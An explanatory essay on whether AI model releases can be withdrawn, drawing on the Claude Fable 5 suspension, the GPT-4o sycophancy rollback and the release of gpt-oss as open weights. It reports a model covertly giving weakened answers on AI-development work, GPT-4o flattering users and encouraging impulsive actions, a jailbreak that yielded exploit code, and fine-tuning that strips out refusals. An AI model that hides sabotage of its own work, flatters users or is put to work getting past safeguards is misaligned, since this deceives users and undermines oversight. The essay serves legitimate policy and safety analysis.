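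A rule that forbids any step with a risk of irreversible harm can forbid both acting and waiting. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) asks whether the precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against dangers before they have proof, gives any useful direction. If launching a medical system might kill some patients and withholding it might kill others, a strict version of the principle forbids both. Sunstein finds the weaker versions sensible, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

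The option-value calculation can account for the losses from delay if someone includes them. In the example, a year's delay takes away 10% of the benefit. Waiting would remain the better choice until the delay took away 75%, when both options would be worth 20. A year's delay could easily take away that much if the product were a treatment for a fast-moving epidemic, though it is harder to see how it could for a slightly better writing assistant. The calculation also assumes that waiting prevents the harm, which may be false if a competitor would release the same product anyway.

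In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein argues that it often makes sense to give something up to keep one's options open while new information comes in. How much to give up should depend on how bad the irreversible harm would be and what people expect to learn, so delay is hardest to justify when nobody has a plan for learning anything from it.

Sunstein also describes a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique. A company that loses 300 in one year can earn it back in another, but nobody can replace an extinct species. The calculations in the example treat all gains and losses as interchangeable, so they may understate the case for caution when the possible loss is unique. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has the same limitation because it lets extra output make up for damage unit for unit, which they acknowledge may not be appropriate for risks to human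 existence.

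## How far can a hosted model be taken back?

Switching off a hosted model undoes the release and the access at almost the same time, whereas CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to undo the first and about ten days to undo the second. The model's effects are harder to undo, and even switching it off is more complicated than it sounds.

### Versions, defaults and errors

A program that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. Some names refer to one fixed version. For example, claude-sonnet-4-20250514 is the May 14, 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Other names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. Customers who use a fixed name keep the same version until the provider retires it, while those who use an alias automatically get improvements and any new faults. People using a chat app often don't choose a model and get the provider's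 default, which the provider can change between conversations.

When a customer's software requests a model that no longer runs, the provider can return an error or pass the request to a different model. An error makes the change obvious but may stop the software. Passing the request on keeps the software running, but its behaviour may change without anyone noticing. Instructions written and tested for one model may work worse on another, so careful customers test everything again before switching.

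Providers announce planned retirements in advance because developers need time to adapt. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. On June 15, 2026, the newsletter Claude Marketplaces reminded developers that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were retiring that day and that calls to them would fail. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back if it still had the software and spare computing power to run it.

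### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers of Claude Fable 5 got no notice. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

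Anthropic almost immediately reversed its decision to hide a restriction on Fable 5. When the model detected work on developing advanced language models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Researchers and developers objected, and the company had backed down by June 10 (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It kept the restriction but promised to tell users whenever it applied, according to *Grounded* (aicentral). The decision was reversible, but anyone who had already relied on a weakened answer had no way of knowing it.

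The larger reversal began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on an unrelated call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

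The two sides give different accounts of Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan's source on the Anthropic side said the company had no warning that the government considered Fable 5 a national security threat until it received an ultimatum.

The rest of the day is easier to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. IsDown, a service that collects companies' status notices, kept copies of Anthropic's notice in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and the AWS notice in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

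| Eastern time, June 12 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive from the Commerce Department | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | IsDown |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to cut off all users in all regions | IsDown |
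| 9:59 pm | Calls to both models return "not found" errors | aicentral |

The AWS time is based on the assumption that the notice used Coordinated Universal Time, as Anthropic's did. Only aicentral gives the exact minute for the errors, but Axios reports that access ended at about 10 pm, as do Herrera and Nolan.

Fable 5 had been public for roughly 80 hours by then, fewer than five of them after the directive. The rollback was the shortest step in the exposure formula, so a faster one would have reduced exposure only slightly. Amazon took up to two days to find the jailbreak, and officials and Anthropic then disagreed for about another day about what it meant.

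The shutdown also affected more people than the directive covered. The directive barred only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A provider can evidently disable a hosted model worldwide in an evening without being able to disable it for just one group.

In Anthropic's apps, new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Programs that requested Fable 5 by name received errors. A reader posted the "currently unavailable" message on the newsletter simonw and added, "I was on a roll, this sucks". Cosmic, a software company whose customers run AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), switched every Fable 5 agent to Opus 4.8. Cosmic claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that this caused no downtime,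 though it is describing its own service.

Opus 4.8 began returning more errors than usual at 10:03 pm, according to the log on IsDown. A rush of redirected users may have caused this, but the log shows errors on at least one Claude model almost every day that week, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

### Why the government acted

Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified it by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn based on a copy of his letter. An administration official gave a more immediate cause in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company's jailbreak had alarmed officials, who tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

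Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). His account is a little awkward for the government, because Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

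Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order. In its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all eight could do it. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the others.

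Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down. But Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, thought the problem was far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

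Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models, because no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak. In the same statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a process set out in law, and it did not object to recalls in general.

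The government in effect applied Google's rule of rolling back first and investigating afterwards. This had some merit, because if officials couldn't tell on Friday afternoon whether the jailbreak was dangerous, a suspension kept their options open. But Google's rule assumes that rolling back is easy and safe, and Anthropic's customers went without the model for all 18 days of the investigation.

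### What came back

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26.

Fable 5 came back as the same model, but with a new classifier that made the product somewhat more restrictive. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials, so it is hard to know whether the classifier did.

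Anthropic could reverse its own suspension of Fable 5, but not everything that other companies had done in response. Cosmic, for example, had redirected agents to Opus 4.8 and left them there until their owners switched them back by hand. Owners who missed the announcement presumably stayed on the older model, perhaps without knowing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a disputed fault, but OpenAI chose to roll back an update in April 2025 over a fault it admitted. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

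Developers often finish training a model by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the new version anyway and later said that was the wrong decision.

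The A/B test failed because comparing a new version with the old one reveals a fault only if the fault makes the measurements worse. Sycophancy probably raised the approval ratings that OpenAI was watching, so the fault looked like an improvement. Gradual rollout can't fix this by itself, since a longer trial with the same measurements might only have made the company more confident in the new version.

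OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took most of that time to notice the fault.

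### When users want the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and the other older models from ChatGPT's menu. It considered GPT-5 better, but many users disagreed. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its manner and described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users could have it back, and the company restored it within days. Businesses using GPT-4o through the API had kept their access throughout.

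This reversal was easy because OpenAI still had the weights and the means to run them. It also suggests that withdrawing a model can itself do harm, since a person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be distressed when it suddenly disappears. GPT-4o became harder to withdraw as people came to rely on it, much as Amazon's Marketplace became harder to close as more merchants built businesses on it. The warmth that some users missed may have been related to the sycophancy that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. If so, keeping the model and removing it both carried risks.

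OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The longer transition had given people six months to try the alternatives, though those still using GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it.

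### What the rollbacks left behind

None of these reversals undid what people had already done with the models. If GPT-4o praised someone's plan to leave a job during those days in April, and the person resigned, restoring the earlier version did not give them the job back. OpenAI would also have struggled to find the people affected, since a conversation log rarely shows what someone did after closing the app.

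A model's outputs also remain after the company withdraws it. Anyone who used Fable 5 in its first 80 hours kept the code it wrote and any vulnerabilities it found. If the government was right about the danger, an attacker who had found the jailbreak on June 10 would have lost access to the model on June 12 but kept the results. Users could also have saved its answers to train another model, a process called distillation.

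The information that customers sent to Fable 5 did not disappear either. Anthropic required customer data for the model to be kept for 30 days, so a company that pasted in its private code on June 11 could expect Anthropic to hold it well after the shutdown. Anthropic can also search these records for jailbreaks that it missed at the time, though by then the attack may already have happened.

Users' dependence on a model is harder to measure. Cosmic's customers could move to Opus 4.8 with little trouble because another company had prepared for the move, but some GPT-4o users saw no other model as a substitute. The harm from withdrawing a model therefore seems to depend more on how easily users can replace it than on the provider's engineering.

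### Who can order a recall

The Fable 5 order was legally an export licence requirement, not a recall. Lutnick imposed it with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model before. Kessler told the House committee that, unlike licence applications, the letters do not require sign-off from other departments. This makes them fast, but it also means fewer people check them.

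It is doubtful whether the power covers hosted models at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but Fable 5's users never receive its weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible for the weights and arguable for some dangerous outputs, but far from clear for ordinary use of the model. He notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

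A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Members of Congress had also written to him on June 18 that the order raised important questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Even with these questions unanswered, the power may influence companies. Kessler said they now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for testing models before release.

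The AI Kill Switch Act, co-introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to build an off switch into their AI systems, according to an opinion piece hostile to the bill, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The bill's supporters worry about systems that act dangerously on their own. Anthropic could already switch off Fable 5, and the argument in June was about who should decide to do so and on what evidence.

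The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there binding. This process is closer to the one Anthropic said it wanted, but it would probably take more than one evening.

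The Act defines withdrawal and recall separately for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall means retrieving it from existing ones or disabling its use. The two differ little in practice for a hosted model, because the provider can do both by switching it off. The Article 93 power took effect on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the Fable 5 order, and the Commission had apparently not used it by early October.

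## Can an open-weight release be taken back?

A developer can withdraw an open-weight model in minutes by deleting the files it offers for download, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

### Why deleting the download recalls nothing

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Neither needs a connection to OpenAI, so downloaded copies would still work if the company deleted the original files.

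*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports over 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models. One user may download a model many times, so probably far fewer people have a copy, but OpenAI has no list of them.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send them directly to another computer even if the developer objects, as users did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024).

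People also modify released models to make new ones. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each variant has its own name and files, so deleting the original doesn't affect it, and a fault in the original may survive in thousands of variants.

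The developer can't see what happens to any of these copies. A person who runs the model at home sends the developer nothing. Companies that host open models for customers know which ones they run and could share what they see, but the developer doesn't learn this by default. If the developer discovers a serious danger a year later, it won't know whom to ask to stop using the model.

| Condition for a reversible launch | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
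|---|---|---|
| The company controls what it released | Yes | No |
| The company notices the fault in time | Often, from its own records | Mostly if outsiders report it |
| The company can restore the earlier state | Usually | Only on its own servers |
| The company can repair the effects | Partly | Rarely, since it doesn't know the users |

An open-weight release fails the first condition outright, and the third with it. OpenAI still has its older models but can't install them on anyone else's computer. Whether the release meets the second condition is less clear, because outside researchers can examine open weights more closely than a hosted model and may find some faults sooner. But finding a fault hours earlier hardly matters, because the time to roll back in the formula for harm before reversal has no upper limit.

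### What a developer can still do

A developer can publish a better model and hope that people switch. Most ordinary users probably will, since they want a model that works well. The developer can also publish a warning, which helps careful businesses that would want to replace a faulty model.

The developer can take legal action against people who break its licence, if it can find them. A licence is more useful against a company with a reputation and money to lose than against an anonymous criminal. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licences prevent much misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models.

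Hosting sites can remove a model's files, which makes the model much harder to find. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face struggle even to identify all the models that violate their policies. Removal also doesn't affect copies on private machines.

All of these measures depend on cooperation. CrowdStrike could not delete its faulty file from crashed machines either, but everyone who had the file wanted it gone, so instructions were enough. A model recall matters most for people who downloaded the model to do harm, and they want to keep it.

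### OpenAI's test of the worst case

OpenAI could not fix gpt-oss after releasing it, so it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous other people could make it. Developers usually test whether the version they publish refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this inadequate, because a determined attacker could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills. They did both to gpt-oss-120b themselves and kept the altered models private.

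The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers would have. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version, with web access, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

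Wallace and colleagues tested whether either version would reach the High capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For comparison, they also tested o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they compared against three open-weight models from Chinese companies as well: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests.

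| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by very little |
| Biology, SecureBio's tests | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | Never better | Not tested |

The one-point lead over o3 probably means little. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and when OpenAI ran the same test on the release version for the model card, o3 came first. The fine-tuned model answered written biology questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

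The cybersecurity training made almost no difference. The original model already answered every request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it used its time and tools badly, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. A wealthy attacker might manage that while searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

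OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. The release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models, but not enough to justify stopping it. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing, which is the kind of delay that option-value theory recommends.

### What the test could not settle

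Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. They had fairly little specialised training data, gave the models simple tools, and did not try to put back the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests measured harmless skills that resemble the dangerous ones. However, they did not fine-tune the rival open models to be dangerous too, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

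OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it turned down was to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.

A more basic limit is that the study estimated the worst case using 2025 methods. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss that August can combine it with better training methods and tools in 2027 or later. A company that hosts its model can repeat its tests every year and withdraw the model if the results get worse. OpenAI can also retest gpt-oss, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

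Part of what OpenAI predicted has already happened. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. They also object that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, without outside oversight. The three reviewers commented on the method but had no say over the release.

Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors are known to have done. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it this way before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable tests, though they may have run some privately.

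### Which attacker to plan for

The result of a worst-case test depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. A model that gives little help to a skilled team might help a beginner a great deal, but a beginner would struggle to fine-tune it. OpenAI described its assumed attacker in some detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, examines how often other companies do the same.

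Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the published safety policies of twelve leading AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. Magic, a small AI company, gives the most specific description, of someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others use phrases such as "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without defining them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

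Zhang proposes that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. This would at least make it possible to compare companies' results, and it would be harder for a company to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the scores.

Vague assumptions about attackers matter more for open weights because the developer can't correct them after release. If the provider of a hosted model underestimates attackers, it can add safeguards once it sees what they do. Yet Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they expect. Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that keep their best models closed.

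Better descriptions would still leave some doubt. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company that wants to publish weights needs evidence of safety, which these tests are least able to provide.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

An attacker can remove a model's refusals more easily than its knowledge. Models acquire most of their knowledge early in training, and developers add the refusals later. A model that refuses to answer a question may therefore still contain the information needed to answer it.

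Researchers have tried two ways of making safeguards last. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to alter. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

Tamper-resistant training has not worked well so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. For every model, the researchers found at least one change that made it comply with more harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. On a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful compliance, each model's worst result was above 0.74.

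People who invent defences often claim that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Inventors usually test the attacks they have thought of, but attackers can try others.

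Data filtering looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter removed, more than ten times as much as models with other defences. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

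But a model that has never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested could resist an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning. Their models were small and not meant to match the best of their size, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a leading model.

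OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved several biology-related datasets in the training text for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full data. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology, probably because half of the filtered data remained. Casper and colleagues caution that companies disclose too little about their filters for exact comparisons. They add that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. It may work poorly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

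Even 10,000 training steps may be a modest obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though an attacker would also need suitable training text, which may be harder to get. A developer also can't improve a safeguard inside weights it has already published, so the safeguard has to withstand every method anyone invents for as long as people keep the files. By contrast, Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks of learning about a jailbreak.

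### How much does one more release add?

Kapoor and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible, but they don't conclude that developers should keep weights private. They ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. If a chatbot gives a criminal only what he could find in a library, releasing its weights adds little risk.

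Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it is nearly harmless if the model adds nothing to what attackers can already download.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. They found that most studies had not properly measured marginal risk. The evidence has improved since then. Zhang describes a trial published in March 2026 in which novices answered questions about biosecurity, some using several leading AI models and others using only internet search. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. This suggests that the models help considerably more than a search engine does, although answering questions is much easier than producing a weapon in a laboratory.

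Using marginal risk to decide what to release also has a weakness, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than 4 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After five releases, open models could score 20 points higher, even though every developer followed the rule. The baseline can't come back down, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

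The marginal risk of gpt-oss, for example, fell while OpenAI was still testing it, even though the model itself hadn't changed. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before testing finished, and OpenAI used them to confirm that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider a model's total risk, so that a series of small advances doesn't carry open models past a dangerous level.

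### Access that nobody can revoke

People who use a model also benefit when it can't be recalled. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days because of a government order, and ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o because OpenAI retired it. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both risks, because no provider or government can switch the model off remotely.

In his AI Frontiers commentary, Ben Brooks calls a closed provider's promises of access and privacy "parchment guarantees", since users must trust the company to keep them. He argues that an open model gives users a technical assurance instead. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to anyone, and it will have the same model next year.

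Scientists benefit for a similar reason. To check a published experiment on a model, other researchers need that exact model, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies undermine such checks by regularly retiring closed models. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings.

These benefits are smaller for people who can't run a large model themselves, because a hosting company that rents them access can cut them off, though they can usually look for another. The developer also can't keep the benefits while removing the danger, because any mechanism that let it disable a terrorist's copy would also let it, or a government, disable the hospital's.

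### The case against keeping open models behind

Brooks accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but he opposes the growing practice among American companies of openly releasing only models well behind their best closed ones. If powerful AI becomes essential to the economy, he argues, this will leave everyone dependent on a few companies for it. He would allow open release by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less drastic means. Others can provide some of the protection. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying.

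He also wants strong evidence before governments impose restrictions. In August 2025, he believed that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That belief is harder to maintain after the 2026 trial with novices. Anthropic also said in February 2026, according to Zhang, that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

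The larger difficulty is that the strongest evidence of a model's danger may come from misuse, after the weights are already public. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later. Brooks could reply that dependence on a few companies is also hard to reverse, and that a temporary restriction may last for years. He does support some precautions before release, including independent testing and sharing the results with government institutes.

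### Deaths now against risks later

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them closed and well protected, but he thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh those deaths.

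His estimate of deaths comes mostly from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the release would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000

The increase would have to be about 0.33% to reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone. Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an attack. One reader thought 0.1% was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists have not used many easier ways to cause great damage.

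He thinks open releases help reduce a larger danger, that AI systems will eventually take control from humans, and he puts the chance of this at roughly 30%. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent it, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. But he doesn't calculate how much they reduce the danger, so his argument compares a rough number with a judgment. He thinks such releases would do more harm than good without this benefit.

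Greenblatt therefore does not campaign for or against publishing these models. He calls publication "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thinks a company that imposed it without an impartial decision would be acting aggressively. He still wants developers to filter out virology data, which he guesses might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three, and to press for better screening of DNA orders. But he thinks open release would probably be bad once models are capable enough to make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or to copy themselves and survive without human help.

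A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which are less dangerous. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also granted that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

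His bargain is riskier than the averages suggest because the release cannot be undone. If the research proved less useful than he hopes, nobody could withdraw the model to stop the deaths. On the other hand, he compares publication with a world without an equally capable open model. If another developer were about to publish one, keeping this model closed would save far fewer lives.

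## Can a capability be withdrawn once others can build it?

A developer that withdraws its own model can't withdraw an ability that other developers also have. Suspending Fable 5 may therefore have done little to hinder attackers. How much a developer gains by withdrawing a model, or by never releasing it, depends on capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the first developer that has it to others.

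### How an ability spreads

Rivals can adopt a developer's published methods, hire its staff, train on its model's answers or steal its weights. They can also see that something works and set out to build it themselves.

A developer can't withdraw a method after publishing it, but it can keep later methods secret. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, argues that publication doesn't necessarily help the companies that are behind, because large American companies can also adopt the methods that DeepSeek publishes. The companies that are behind also have much less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

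Distillation requires answers from the model, so a developer can still limit it after launch by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, or offering its best model only to selected customers. But it can't take back answers that a rival has already saved. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, though the smallest lost much of its ability. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power.

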